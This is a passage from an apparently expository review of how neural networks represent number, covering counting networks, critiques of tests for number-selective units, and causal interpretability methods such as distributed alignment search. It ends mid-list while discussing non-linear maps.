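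An ordinary convolutional network got 99.9 per cent right with familiar letters and brightness levels, but only 63.0 per cent when both were new. It had evidently learned something tied to how the training images looked. Thompson and colleagues' own network scored 99.0 per cent with familiar letters and brightness levels and 97.1 per cent with new ones.

Their network processes an image through 12 glimpses, each sharpest at its centre. One input stream carries the glimpse's contents and the other carries its location. A recurrent module combines the two and keeps a running state from one glimpse to the next. Its output goes to a layer of 36 units, one for each place where a letter can appear. The researchers trained this layer to mark the places that contain letters, and a final layer turns the resulting map into a number.

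Location is useful because the letters in an image are identical. Three glimpses of an F could come from three letters, or from two letters with one seen twice. When Thompson and colleagues trained and tested the network without locations, its accuracy on the hardest test fell to 48.0 per cent. Without the contents of the glimpses, accuracy was 80.4 per cent, because the pattern of locations is often enough to determine the number. In a harder version, the network had to ignore up to two copies of the letter A. Removing the contents then reduced accuracy from 95.5 to 42.1 per cent, because locations alone don't show which letters to count.

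The researchers wrote a program that solves a simplified version of the task with explicit rules, to work out when the task requires both streams. The program first infers where the letters are from the glimpse locations, and checks the glimpse contents only when the locations are ambiguous. The network without glimpse contents did worst on the images for which the program needed the most checks. This is evidence about what the task requires, but the full network may not follow the program's rules.

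The units in the recurrent module had preferred numbers, and their tuning curves fit a logarithmic scale better than a linear one. More units preferred the ends of the range than the middle, as in some monkey recordings. Many also became steadily more or less active over successive glimpses. Thompson and colleagues think these features match recordings from the parietal cortex.

Nasr and colleagues' network also had units with preferred numbers and tuning on a compressed scale, but it processes the whole image in a single pass, with no glimpses, memory or map. So two very different computations produced similar tuning curves.

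Behaviour can provide further evidence. Thompson and colleagues asked 24 people to count letters while either moving their eyes freely or looking at the centre of the screen. Keeping their eyes still reduced accuracy by 16.6 percentage points when there were other letters to ignore. Without those letters, the reduction was 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The network reproduced this difference, but only if it still received changing locations while its glimpses stayed at the centre. Thompson and colleagues interpret these locations as attention moving without the eyes, which is plausible but is an extra assumption needed to fit the results.

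Training on number can also produce tuning that was absent before. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes a network with layers named after visual areas V1, V2 and V3 and the intraparietal sulcus (IPS), the fold that contains VIP and LIP. Tuning curves like those of monkey cells appeared only in the IPS layer, and only after training on number. Untrained versions of AlexNet did show such curves, so random connections evidently produce them in some network designs but not all.

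### Counting with a robot arm

Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, collected images from a camera on a robot arm as the arm moved to each object in a set of one to ten, in turn. They trained a recurrent network to count the objects and predict the arm's next position. With a tenth of the training data, this network counted correctly 96.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for a network that used only the images.

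That comparison exaggerates the benefit. Both networks started with visual layers pretrained on ImageNet, which helped the robot network but harmed the other one. Without pretraining, the robot network scored 90.1 per cent and the other 75.4 per cent, and with all the data they scored 100.0 and 97.6 per cent. Even when Shangguan and colleagues shuffled the arm positions among the training examples, making them incorrect, the pretrained network still scored 96.6 per cent. They conclude that the additional prediction task helps by constraining how the network learns, not by supplying information about number.

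In the layer Shangguan and colleagues analysed, 144 of 512 units (28.1 per cent) became more active as the count increased, and 140 (27.3 per cent) became less active. A logarithmic curve fitted the average activity of both groups well. The remaining 228 showed no significant selectivity. The researchers also present three units with peaks at two, five and eight, but their classification has no separate category for such units, so it is unclear how common they are.

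They also found that, as the robot counted, the activity of the whole layer moved around a circle. The angle at which it stopped increased by about 31 degrees for each additional object, and the correlation between angle and count was 0.97. But the arm moves to one object at a time, so the count increases with the number of steps. The angle could therefore measure progress through the sequence instead of the number of objects. Showing the network a step without a new object would help separate these possibilities.

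### Which code appears under which training?

Zorzi and Testolin also describe a simulation by Hope and colleagues that used evolution instead of training. In a population of 200 simulated animals, each controlled by a small network, those that collected food fastest were more likely to pass on their connections. Many of the resulting networks could choose the larger of two amounts of food, and these used a summation code. But their task was easier than vision because each item of food activated exactly one input unit, as in Verguts and Fias's model.

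| Network | What shaped its connections | Code reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stoianov and Zorzi's generative network | Reproducing images of objects | Rising and falling units |
| Zorzi and Testolin, before learning | Fixed filters and random connections | 23 rising or falling units by one method, 108 with preferred numbers by another |
| Zorzi and Testolin, after learning | Reproducing images of objects | 62 and 135 by the same methods |
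| Hope and colleagues' simulated animals | Evolution for collecting food | Rising and falling units |
| Nasr and colleagues | Naming objects in photographs | 9.6% with preferred numbers, including 0.5% classed as summation units |
| AlexNet tested with mosaics | Naming objects in photographs | Total output rises with number |
| Jang and colleagues | Random shuffling | 9.58% with preferred numbers, fed by rising and falling units |
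| Network with an IPS layer | Training on number | Preferred numbers after training |
| Thompson and colleagues | Counting letters over several glimpses | Preferred numbers, with activity that builds up or declines |
| Shangguan and colleagues | Counting objects and predicting arm positions | 28.1% rising, 27.3% falling, some with peaks |

The type of training does not predict which code a network develops. Both codes appear in networks trained to reproduce images and in networks trained to count. Findings conflict across networks, much as they do across brain recordings. Some of the conflict probably comes from real differences between networks, and some from which layer researchers examined and how they defined a number unit.

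Someone who wants to include the code in an answer key would therefore have to measure it in the network being tested. The analysis would have to detect both responses that change steadily with number and responses that peak at a particular number, and it would have to test numbers well beyond each supposed peak.

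## Are the number units in networks real, and do they do any work?

Nasr and colleagues classified 9.6 per cent of the units in their object-naming network as number-selective, after showing it seven images for each combination of number and stimulus set. Zhang and Wu repeated the test with more images in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). About 2 per cent of the units passed with 20 images per combination, and none passed with 80.

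Zhang and Wu also ran the test, with the original seven images per combination, on an untrained network of the same design with random weights. In this network, 12.8 per cent of units passed, a larger share than in the trained network. When Zhang and Wu averaged the responses of units with the same preferred number, even the random network produced peaked tuning curves like those of monkey cells. Its units also stopped passing as the number of images grew.

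Zhang and Wu conclude that the original claim is wrong and rested on too small a sample. Their measurements do show that the share of number-selective units is not a stable property of a network. But a unit could drop out of the count because it never responded to number, or because it responded to number and also slightly to something else.

### Why more images make the units disappear

Zhang and Wu blame the small number of images (336) relative to units (37,632). With that many units, some will pass by luck, and a short calculation that Zhang and Wu do not make shows how many.

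Suppose that no unit responds to number or appearance, and that each unit's activity simply varies at random from image to image. Each unit then has a 1 per cent chance of showing the significant effect of number that the test requires, and a 99 per cent chance of avoiding each of the two results that would disqualify it, an effect of the stimulus set and an interaction. If we treat these chances as independent, the expected number of units that pass is

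0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 37,632 ≈ 369.

Nasr and colleagues found 3,601 number units, nearly ten times as many as chance would produce, so chance does not explain most of them. It also does not explain why the units disappear with 80 images per combination. The 1 per cent threshold does not depend on the number of images, so random activity would still produce about 369 passes. If none pass, nearly every active unit must have shown a detectable effect of the stimulus set or an interaction.

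Extra images make it easier to detect both an effect of number, which helps a unit pass, and an effect of appearance, which makes it fail. A unit that responds strongly to number might average 9.88 in one stimulus set, 10.00 in another and 10.12 in the third, with a standard deviation of 1 among its responses to images of the same kind. The stimulus set changes its average response by only about 1 per cent. The last column of the table gives the probability that the analysis misses this effect.

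| Images per combination | Units that passed (Zhang and Wu) | Expected from random activity | Chance of missing the invented unit's small effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 85% |
| 20 | About 2% | 1.0% | 44% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.0% | Under 1% |

This unit would usually count as number-selective with seven images per combination and almost never with 80, although the unit itself is the same. Few units are likely to have exactly the same average response to different kinds of picture, so with enough images, almost no network will have units that count as number-selective. The test is flawed because failing to detect an effect of appearance does not prove that there is none.

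A better test would set a limit in advance on the effect of appearance, such as a tenth of the effect of number. A unit would pass only if the data showed that its effect of appearance was below that limit. Using more images would then make the classification more accurate instead of steadily shrinking the list of number units. Researchers could also skip the pass-or-fail classification and report how much of each unit's variation comes from number and how much from appearance, as DeWind and colleagues did for people's choices.

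The share also depends on the images and on noise. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder used 40 images per combination, and 10.47 per cent of units passed, far more than Zhang and Wu's results would suggest. In the untrained version of the network, 16.91 per cent passed. But Nasr and Nieder tested only the numbers from zero to four. They also added random noise to the output of every convolutional unit, because pictures with no dots are all identical and would otherwise produce identical responses. Noise makes small effects of appearance harder to detect, which may be why so many units passed.

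Nasr and Nieder point out that neuroscientists use the same test to find number neurons in animals. The percentages reported for monkeys should therefore also depend on how many trials the researchers recorded and how noisy the cells were. The cells may still be real, but finding "about 10 per cent" of them in both a brain and a network is weak evidence that the two work alike.

The way researchers select units can determine the shape of the code they find, as well as the number of units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes this problem in language models. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with number turned up only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily, because linear correlation can miss peaks. For example, a neuron that responds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 to the numbers one to five responds most strongly to three, but its linear correlation with number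 is zero. Using a method that could detect peaks, the researchers found number neurons with bell-shaped responses in every model they tested.

They also checked whether these neurons responded to number or just to particular digits, by comparing each neuron's tuning curve for numerals ("17") with its curve for number words ("seventeen"). In three families of models, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70. Randomly chosen neurons reached 0.30 to 0.51, so part of the agreement is not specific to the neurons they selected.

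A list of number units would therefore be a poor answer key for testing interpretability methods. The list for the same network could contain 3,601 units or none, depending on the number of images.

### Judging number with hardly any number units

A network may still represent number even if no unit passes the test. Zhang and Wu provide evidence of this, although they use it to make a different point. They trained a network of the same design to sort images of dots into 16 classes, one for each number that Nasr and colleagues had used. It correctly classified 95.6 per cent of new images of the same kind, and 68.4 per cent of the units in its last convolutional layer were number-selective. This time the result hardly depended on the sample, since about 60 per cent still passed with 100 images per combination.

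Zhang and Wu then made the dots vary in size by 50 per cent more than in training. Accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent, and with 100 images per combination no units met the criterion. They take this as evidence that the network had not learned an abstract concept of number. The drop in accuracy supports them, because preschool children would not be confused by a modest change in the size of the dots. But 64.2 per cent is still about ten times the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing among 16 classes, so the network was using information about number that the criterion did not detect.

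The network's errors also followed a pattern. Accuracy stayed high for one, two and four dots, and the answers became more spread out from six dots upwards. Zhang and Wu compare this to subitizing in people. The comparison is loose because the network never saw three dots and Zhang and Wu changed only one aspect of the images.

One explanation for the disappearing units in object-trained networks is that dots are too unlike the photographs used in training. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) tested this in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, using computer-generated pictures of everyday objects such as bottles, milk cartons and doughnuts. They trained one network to identify the objects, one to identify how many there were and one to do both. They then applied the selectivity test with 1,000 images for each of the 16 numbers.

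| Training | Number-selective units (of 37,632) | Preferred numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 147 (0.39%) | Mostly one, otherwise small numbers |
| Naming objects and judging number | 71 (0.19%) | Mostly one, some from 16 to 20, and 30 |
| Judging number | 19 (0.05%) | 28 and 30 |

The object-naming network had the most number-selective units, yet classifiers trained on the activity of any of its layers were poor at telling the number of objects. The two networks trained on number did much better. On new pictures of familiar objects, the network trained only on number had an F1 score of 0.64, and the network trained on both tasks had a score of 0.69. (An F1 score combines how often an answer such as "six" is correct with how many of the actual sixes the network identifies. A perfect score is 1.) Both networks did worse with unfamiliar objects.

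In the training pictures, Brandes and colleagues shrank the objects as their number rose to keep the total area constant, so the networks could have judged number from object size. On another set of pictures, where the objects did not shrink in this way, performance was significantly worse only for pictures of two objects, so the networks were not relying mainly on size.

The 19 selective units in the number network cannot account for its performance, since they all prefer 28 or 30 and the network also recognises small numbers. Other units must carry most of the information. Brandes and colleagues conclude that number is spread across patterns of activity in many units, which is plausible, but the low counts are not strong evidence for it. All three shares are below the 1 per cent that random activity would produce. This suggests that the sample, like Zhang and Wu's, was large enough to detect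 slight effects of appearance in nearly every unit. Some of the rejected units might respond strongly to number and only weakly to the type of picture.

Two networks of very similar design were trained to judge number, but the share of units selective for number was about 60 per cent in one study and 0.05 per cent in the other. The share reflects the pictures and the test more than how well a network judges number.

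### What happens when researchers remove the units?

Even if researchers agreed on which units are selective, they would still have to show that those units matter. Nasr and Nieder tried to show this by silencing some of them. They first trained a classifier to tell how many dots were in a picture, from zero to four, using only the activity of the number-selective units. It was right 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When they silenced all the units that preferred zero, by setting their activity to 0, the classifier became much worse at recognising pictures with no dots. Silencing the same number of units with other preferences left its recognition of zero intact but impaired its recognition of the other numbers.

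Nasr and Nieder describe this as evidence that the units are functionally relevant. Such a specific impairment would be impressive in an animal, because the animal's own brain makes the judgement. But this classifier, like the one in the 2019 study, is a probe that the researchers added, and its only inputs are the units in question. It had learned to answer "zero" when the zero-preferring units were active, so it was bound to fail when they were silenced.

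Setting the units to 0 also gives the classifier false evidence, in addition to removing information. A unit tuned to zero is most active when the picture is empty and becomes less active as dots appear, so switching it off imitates its response to a picture with several dots. Replacing each unit's activity with its average over all pictures would avoid some of this problem. Setting units to 0 caused similar problems when Geng and colleagues tested circuits in language models.

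A more informative test is to remove the selective units from a layer and train a new classifier on the rest. Brandes and colleagues report that Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) did this in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*. In that study's object-trained network, excluding the selective units made number easier to read from the remaining activity. A classifier using only the units identified with dots could not tell numbers apart above chance in realistic images.

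The improvement shows that the remaining units contained enough information about number without the selective units. But the selective units weren't necessarily interfering with the network. A classifier with fewer inputs often makes fewer mistakes on new images because it has fewer irrelevant patterns to learn. Removing equally many random units instead would show whether the selective units were special.

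Researchers often compare a network with people by checking which items each treats as similar. If people find seven and eight more alike than two and eight, a network that represents number in a similar way should produce more similar activity for seven and eight. The usual comparison gives every unit equal weight. In *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Truong, Noei and Karami (2024) instead used pruning to keep only the units that best reproduce people's similarity judgements. They conclude that number-selective units are not critical to how the whole population of units represents number.

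Truong (2026), in *Modeling Cognition by Pruning and Topography-Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that the units kept by pruning often did not overlap with the number-selective ones and fitted the behavioural data better. The better fit is partly a result of the method, since pruning chooses units to fit that data. The lack of overlap is more informative, because it means that two reasonable ways of finding the units that matter for number, one based on their tuning and the other on human judgements, can select different units in the same layer.

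One classifier needed the number-selective units, while another did better without them. A claim based on an interpretability method that "these units are necessary for number" should therefore specify which system needs them, what other inputs that system has, and whether it could adapt to losing them.

### The same accuracy from different representations

If lists of units are unreliable, researchers can instead measure how well a classifier reads number from a whole layer. This avoids the arbitrary cutoff, but a high score can still hide important differences.

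*Counting Training Creates Number-Biased Representations in Deep Neural Networks* compares how easily number and the total area of the dots can be read from ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network. Area was easier to read before any training and after the network had learned to classify photographs. When the researchers trained the network to count, number became much easier to read than area after a single pass through the training images. By the end, number accounted for 95 per cent of the variation along the main axis of the network's activity, and area for none. A classifier that could read number from the network trained on photographs would show that the information was there, but not that it was prominent in the representation.

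The results also depend on the choice of images. Chapalain and colleagues used realistic computer-generated scenes and varied both the objects and the backgrounds. They could decode the number of objects across these changes from networks trained on object recognition, but not from untrained networks, which seemed to encode simple statistics of the scene. Untrained networks do much better with plain dots, so success with dots alone is weak evidence that a network represents number in a form that carries over to other scenes.

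Cho and colleagues found a difference between trained and untrained networks that barely showed up in either the test for number-selective units or a simple comparison task. They first took the usual measurements on AlexNet. In the untrained network, 7.7 per cent of units were number-selective. After training on more than a million photographs, 5.7 per cent were, with sharper tuning. A classifier that used 256 of these units to decide which of two pictures had more dots was right 84.5 per cent of the time before training and 85.4 per cent after. By these measures, training had improved the network's sense of number very little.

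The researchers then made the pictures harder by mixing white and black dots. Suppose one picture has four white dots out of six and another has ten out of 20. The first has the higher proportion of white dots (two thirds against a half), but the second has more of them. The researchers trained a classifier on the network's activity to pick the picture with the higher proportion. When that picture had fewer white dots, as in this example, the classifier was right 49.9 per cent of the time with the untrained network and 60.6 per cent with the trained one.

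An overall score would have hidden most of this gap. Count and proportion agreed in four fifths of the test pairs, and on those the untrained network scored 76.9 per cent and the trained one 78.9 per cent. Across all pairs, their scores were about 71.5 and 75.2 per cent, a difference of under four points, compared with almost 11 points on the conflicting pairs.

The conflict task tests judgements of proportion, however, and the results for number are less striking. Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers to pick the picture with more dots when the pictures differed by one dot. The untrained network scored 57.4 per cent when number and proportion agreed and 58.4 per cent when they conflicted, so conflict didn't lower its score. The trained network scored 71.3 and 68.1 per cent. Training the network improved fine judgements of number with or without conflict, which the easier comparison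 task had not shown.

### How separate are number and proportion?

Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the network arranges the two quantities in its activation space. For each number of dots from 1 to 30, they averaged AlexNet's activity over all pictures with that many dots. They defined the number subspace as the direction along which these 30 averages varied most. They did the same for seven levels of proportion, but kept two directions as the proportion subspace.

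They measured how separate the quantities were in two ways. The *angle* is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. At 0° the subspaces share a direction, and at 90° a change along one causes no movement along the other. Individual pictures with the same number and proportion form a cloud of points in activation space, and *overlap* measures how much the clouds for different combinations intersect, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical).

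Training increased the angle and reduced the overlap in all 12 networks that Cho and colleagues studied. The table shows five of them. Conflict accuracy is a network's accuracy at judging proportion when relying on the count of white dots would give the opposite answer.

| Network | Conflict accuracy, untrained → trained | Angle | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.9% → 60.6% | 5.8° → 31.6° | 0.28 → 0.08 |
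| ResNet-50 | 49.9% → 82.4% | 0.4° → 24.9° | 0.69 → 0.11 |
| DenseNet121 | 55.0% → 78.8% | 2.4° → 11.7° | 0.53 → 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.9% → 95.0% | 17.8° → 20.6° | 0.19 → 0.07 |
| UniCL Swin-T | 58.8% → 61.3% | 18.1° → 18.8° | 0.25 → 0.15 |

The angles remain far below 90° even after training, so the two quantities are still partly entangled. The angle also doesn't predict how accurate a network is when the two quantities conflict. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 gained 33 points in accuracy although its angle grew by less than three degrees, while AlexNet gained only 11 points with an increase of almost 26 degrees.

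Comparing networks cannot separate the effects of the angle and the overlap, because training changes both at once, along with much else. Cho and colleagues edited the activity of trained networks directly, changing one property while leaving the other nearly the same. They changed the overlap by stretching or shrinking each cloud around its centre, which left the centres in place and so did not change the angle. For example, if a cloud's centre is at 10 along some direction and one picture is at 12, making the cloud four times as wide moves the picture to 18, and making the cloud a quarter as wide moves the picture to 10.5. They changed the angle by smoothly bending the arrangement of points by up to 15 degrees either way.

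After each edit, they trained new classifiers to read number and proportion, then repeated the removal test without retraining the classifiers. They replaced the removed subspace's activity with its average to avoid the problem with setting it to zero.

Stretching the clouds made both quantities harder to read and increased the damage from the removal. The angle between the quantities' directions affected the damage but barely affected accuracy. To see how this is possible, suppose a network has two units, A and B. Each extra dot changes their activity by (1, 0) and each step up in proportion changes it by (0.8, 0.6), so the directions are 37° apart. Unit A responds to both quantities, but a classifier can compute A − (4/3)B, which increases by 1 with every dot and stays the same when the proportion changes. Such a combination exists at any angle above zero, so a newly trained classifier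 can often read number accurately even when the directions are close together.

After the proportion direction is removed, an extra dot changes the activity by (0.36, −0.48) instead of (1, 0), so a classifier that relies on A receives about a third of its original signal. A classifier that computes A − (4/3)B is unaffected, because it already ignores the proportion direction. Real classifiers probably fall between these two, since cancelling proportion completely can amplify noise. If the two directions had been at right angles, the removal would not have affected the signal for number.

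If researchers think an interpretability method has found "the number subspace", a useful check would be to remove that subspace and see whether the error for other quantities increases. This check gave mixed results in AlexNet. Removing proportion increased the average error for number by 3.22 dots before training and by 1.97 after, but removing number increased the error for proportion slightly more after training than before.

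In their editing experiment, Cho and colleagues edited only one trained copy of each network, and they describe the results as a summary, not a statistical test. To stretch the clouds, they had to know the correct number and proportion for every test picture, so the edit is useful for studying representations, but a network couldn't do it for itself.

Cho and colleagues also report an exception that shows a single score can mislead. An AlexNet trained only on random noise scored 72.5 per cent on the conflicting pairs, compared with 60.6 per cent for the network trained on photographs. But its angle was only 1.6° and its overlap was 0.56. It scored only 52.3 per cent on the pairs where count and proportion agreed, and number estimates based on its activity were worse than always guessing the middle number. They do not know why. A tendency to pick the picture with fewer white dots would produce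 this pattern, since that choice is right on conflicting pairs and wrong on the others.

The functional independence described by Cho and colleagues and the functional relevance reported by Nasr and Nieder are both properties of classifiers that the researchers added to the networks. Researchers could test whether an object-trained network itself uses number by removing its number subspace, passing the altered activity to the layers that name the object, and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random subspace of the same size. If removing the number subspace reduced accuracy more, the network would be using number or something closely tied to it, such as texture or the amount of clutter in a scene. Without such a result, an answer key for one of these networks can include how well number can be read from its activity, but not what the network does with number.

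## Can causal methods recover the algorithm of a network that counts?

Grant and colleagues trained networks only to reproduce a number, so they did not need an added classifier. If changing such a network's activity makes it produce three items instead of seven, the change has affected the network's own behaviour.

Grant and colleagues adapted the task from a 2004 study of people in Amazonia whose language lacks number words. Each network reads n items one after another, then a trigger, and must respond with n items followed by an end marker. n ranges from 1 to 20, but 4, 9, 14 and 17 never appear in training, so the researchers can check whether the networks generalise. The networks learn only by predicting the next token, and no label gives the number of items. A response is correct only if it has exactly the right length. The researchers trained the networks to more than 99 per cent accuracy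 before analysing them.

Some of the networks were recurrent (GRUs and LSTMs, two standard designs). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores everything it retains from earlier tokens in a hidden state, a list of numbers. The other networks were small transformers, which can access all earlier tokens at every step.

The task had several versions. In the *different-token* version, the items to be counted were three kinds of token, and the response used a fourth. In the *same-token* version, the items shown and the items produced were all the same token, so only the trigger separated them.

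### Three programs with the same answers

Grant and colleagues compared the networks with three short programs that solve the task. The table shows what each program stores after receiving ten items and producing three.

| Program | How it works | After 10 shown and 3 produced | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-down | One count rises with each item shown and falls with each item produced | 7 | The count is 0 |
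| Two counters | One count for items shown, another for items produced | 10 and 3 | The counts are equal |
| Recompute | No running count; at each step, adds 1 for every item shown and subtracts 1 for every item produced | Ten 1s and three −1s | The sum is 0 |

The first two programs also store whether they are in the showing or responding phase. From this point, all three programs produce seven more items and stop. Their outputs also match on every other sequence, so the networks' ordinary behaviour is not enough to determine which program describes them best.

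An interchange intervention can recover the algorithm. Suppose the up-down program has seen ten items and produced three responses, so its count is 7. In a second run, it has seen five items and produced two responses, so its count is 3. If a researcher replaces the 7 in the first run with the 3 from the second, the program produces three more responses and stops. Its total of six responses is wrong for a sequence of ten items, but it is the correct result of the swap.

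The two-counter program stores the number of items shown and the number produced separately, so it has no single count to swap. If the researcher replaces the number shown with 5, the number produced stays at 3 and the program produces two more items. If the researcher instead replaces the number produced with 2, the number shown stays at 10 and the program produces eight more. The two programs therefore predict different mistakes.

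### How distributed alignment search works

A count has a name and a place in a program, but in a network it may be spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes an alignment as a pairing of each variable in a program with part of a network's activity, together with a rule for turning that activity into a value of the variable. Distributed alignment search learns such a pairing as follows:

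1. The researcher chooses a variable, such as the up-down count, and decides how many dimensions, k, it may occupy.
2. The network runs on two sequences, and the researcher records its hidden state at one point in each. The *target* is the state to be altered, and the *source* supplies the new value.
3. A rotation describes both states with a new set of axes. The activity is the same, but each new axis can combine many units.
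4. The first k coordinates of the source replace those of the target. The target's other coordinates stay as they were.
5. The researcher reverses the rotation, puts the resulting state into the target run and lets the network continue.
6. The researcher compares the network's output with what the program would produce after the same swap. A training procedure adjusts the rotation to bring the two closer, without changing the network.

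In symbols, the new state is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source],

where Q is the rotation, I leaves every coordinate unchanged and D selects the first k coordinates. In the invented network of two units described earlier, the count was A + B, so a rotation of 45 degrees would put it on an axis of its own. Nobody can guess the right rotation for a hidden state of 128 dimensions, so Grant and colleagues learned it from 10,000 swaps. They then tried new swaps and measured how often every later token matched the program's prediction. This score is the *interchange accuracy*.

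### What the recurrent networks do

In the different-token version, the recurrent networks matched the up-down program well. Swapping the count gave the predicted behaviour on 94.6 per cent of trials for GRUs and 99.3 per cent for LSTMs. Scores for the variables of the two-counter program were between 42 and 54 per cent. Grant and colleagues conclude that these networks have a variable for the count, although nobody gave them number symbols or built a counter into them.

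Looking for single units that resemble a counter would have been misleading. The swap of two count-tracking units mentioned earlier, which gave the predicted behaviour only 39.9 per cent of the time, was in an LSTM with just 20 units. Its errors had no consistent pattern, such as stopping one item too early. When the researchers instead swapped activity along a single learned direction involving all 20 units, the score was 82.6 per cent. (For this they used the more flexible kind of map described below.)

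Activity along that direction also shows where the network departs from the program. It moves in nearly equal steps as items appear, as a count should, but takes one more step in the same direction at the trigger. It then jumps back two steps at the first response and returns to zero one step at a time. The up-down program summarises this behaviour well but omits the extra step and the two-step jump.

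Early in training, when the GRUs could not yet do the task, interchange accuracy was close to zero. It rose at about the same time as task accuracy, which indicates that the rotation did not simply create a counter. GRUs with more units also tended to align better. Grant and colleagues suggest that with more dimensions, two variables are more likely to lie at right angles, as a rotation requires.

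### Swaps that fail more often for large numbers

Interchange accuracy fell gradually as the counts in a swap got larger and as the old and new counts got further apart. If the networks stored each count as a separate symbol, the errors would not depend on the values, so Grant and colleagues call the networks' variables "graded". They compare the pattern with the size and distance effects in people.

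The parallel with the human size effect is reasonable, but the distance effect is reversed. A larger difference between two numbers makes them easier for people to compare, but it made the swaps fail more often. The networks do resemble people in that their performance changes smoothly with the numbers involved.

Grant and colleagues point out that even the effect of size may come from uneven training data. A network counting to 20 passes through every smaller number, so across the 16 lengths used in training, every sequence includes a count of one but only the longest reaches 20. The swaps used to learn the rotation had the same imbalance. The errors could come from the network, which had less practice with large counts, or from the search for the rotation, which had fewer examples of swapping them. Training both the network and the rotation on equal numbers of large and small counts would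 help separate these explanations.

### Why small transformers recompute the answer

The transformers reached similar accuracy in a different way. Grant and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state at the latest position, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. If that state held a running count, the network should have continued as if it were in the other sequence, but it kept to its original behaviour in 96.4 per cent of trials. When they searched the transformers for an up-down count, interchange accuracy was only 11 to 13 per cent.

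The recompute program fitted much better. Its variable is each token's contribution, plus one or minus one. Swapping this variable gave the predicted behaviour 80.0 per cent of the time in transformers that receive information about each token's position. These networks could partly solve the task by using position, since a later trigger meant more items. Grant and colleagues then trained transformers on sequences with meaningless extra tokens, which made position an unreliable guide to number, and the score rose to 93.5 per cent.

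They also prove that a transformer with so few layers cannot build a running count one step at a time. Each position would need the finished count from the previous position, which it can read only one layer later. Each step therefore needs another layer, so a running count of 20 items would need at least 20 layers. A two-layer transformer can still add up the contributions of all earlier tokens at once, but it has to repeat the whole sum at every step.

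The method thus detected a difference between the networks' algorithms that their accuracy on the task did not show. This is encouraging for a benchmark, although each kind of network would need its own reference algorithm to check results against.

### One network, two programs

The result is less clear in the same-token version. With a rotation, the GRUs scored only 37.0 per cent for the up-down count and no more than about 40 per cent for either variable of the two-counter program. Grant and colleagues therefore tried a general reversible linear map, which is more flexible because it can stretch the axes and set them at different angles, while a rotation keeps them at right angles.

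The table gives interchange accuracy for both kinds of map.

| Network and version | Map | Up-down: count | Two counters: items shown | Two counters: items produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different tokens | Rotation | 94.6% | 48.1% | 41.7% |
| GRU, different tokens | Linear | 99.1% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| GRU, same token | Rotation | 37.0% | 25.0% | 40.2% |
| GRU, same token | Linear | 99.1% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
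| LSTM, different tokens | Rotation | 99.3% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| LSTM, different tokens | Linear | 99.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| LSTM, same token | Rotation | 95.8% | 86.0% | 80.1% |
| LSTM, same token | Linear | 99.2% | 98.5% | 97.0% |

With a linear map, three of the four kinds of network score above 95 per cent for both programs, and the fourth scores about 92 per cent for the two-counter program. A researcher who tested only one program with this map could have concluded that the network uses that program.

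Grant and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs' variables are closely related. The up-down count is the number of items shown minus the number produced, and a linear map can express one variable in terms of others. This explains how a network with two counters could seem to have a single count. But a single count doesn't determine the two counters, since a count of seven could come from ten items shown and three produced, or from eight and one. For swaps of the two counters to work, the network's state must contain more than the difference.

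The network need not use that information, as another invented network with two units shows. Unit U is the number of items shown minus the number produced, and the output depends only on U. Unit V is a tenth of the sequence's length so far, counting both items shown and items produced. After ten items shown and three produced, the state (U, V) is (7, 1.3). After five shown and two produced, it is (3, 0.7).

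This network follows the up-down program, since it stops when U reaches zero and does not use V. But a linear map can recover the number of items shown as (U + 10V)/2 and the number produced as (10V − U)/2. Suppose a researcher uses this map to change the number shown from ten to five while keeping the number produced at three. The new state is (2, 0.8), and the network produces two more items, as the two-counter program would. A test using this map would therefore give the two-counter program a perfect score, even though the network does not follow it.

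A rotation would avoid this mistake. Each item shown moves the state by (1, 0.1) and each item produced moves it by (−1, 0.1). These directions are nearly opposite, so axes at right angles cannot separate the two counts. The different-token networks have the same pattern of scores as this example. The up-down program scores high with either a rotation or a linear map, but the two-counter program scores high only with a linear map. These networks may work in a similar way to the example, though the scores alone cannot establish it.

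The rotation is not always the better test, because a network could use variables whose directions are not perpendicular. In the same-token GRU that Grant and colleagues plotted, the activity moved along a line as items appeared. At the trigger, it returned to the start of a parallel line and then moved in the same direction again. Its speed during the response depended on the number of items.

A fourth program, written to describe this movement, works like a progress bar with a length of 20. Each item shown advances the bar by one, and the trigger resets it. If there were five items, each response then advances the bar by four, so it fills after five responses. The program scored 58.1 per cent with a rotation, which was still low. With a linear map it scored 89.4 per cent for a same-token GRU and 72.2 per cent for a different-token one.

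Grant and colleagues use these last results as a control, to show that linear maps do not fit every program well. The scores are lower because progress while responding depends on the ratio of items produced to items shown, and adding or subtracting the two counts cannot give a ratio. But the 89 per cent that counts as a poor fit here is only three points below the 92 per cent that counts as a good fit for two counters in the different-token GRUs. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a high score with a linear map is less informative about which program a network has learned.

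### Maps that can fit almost anything

More flexible maps make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with any program for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
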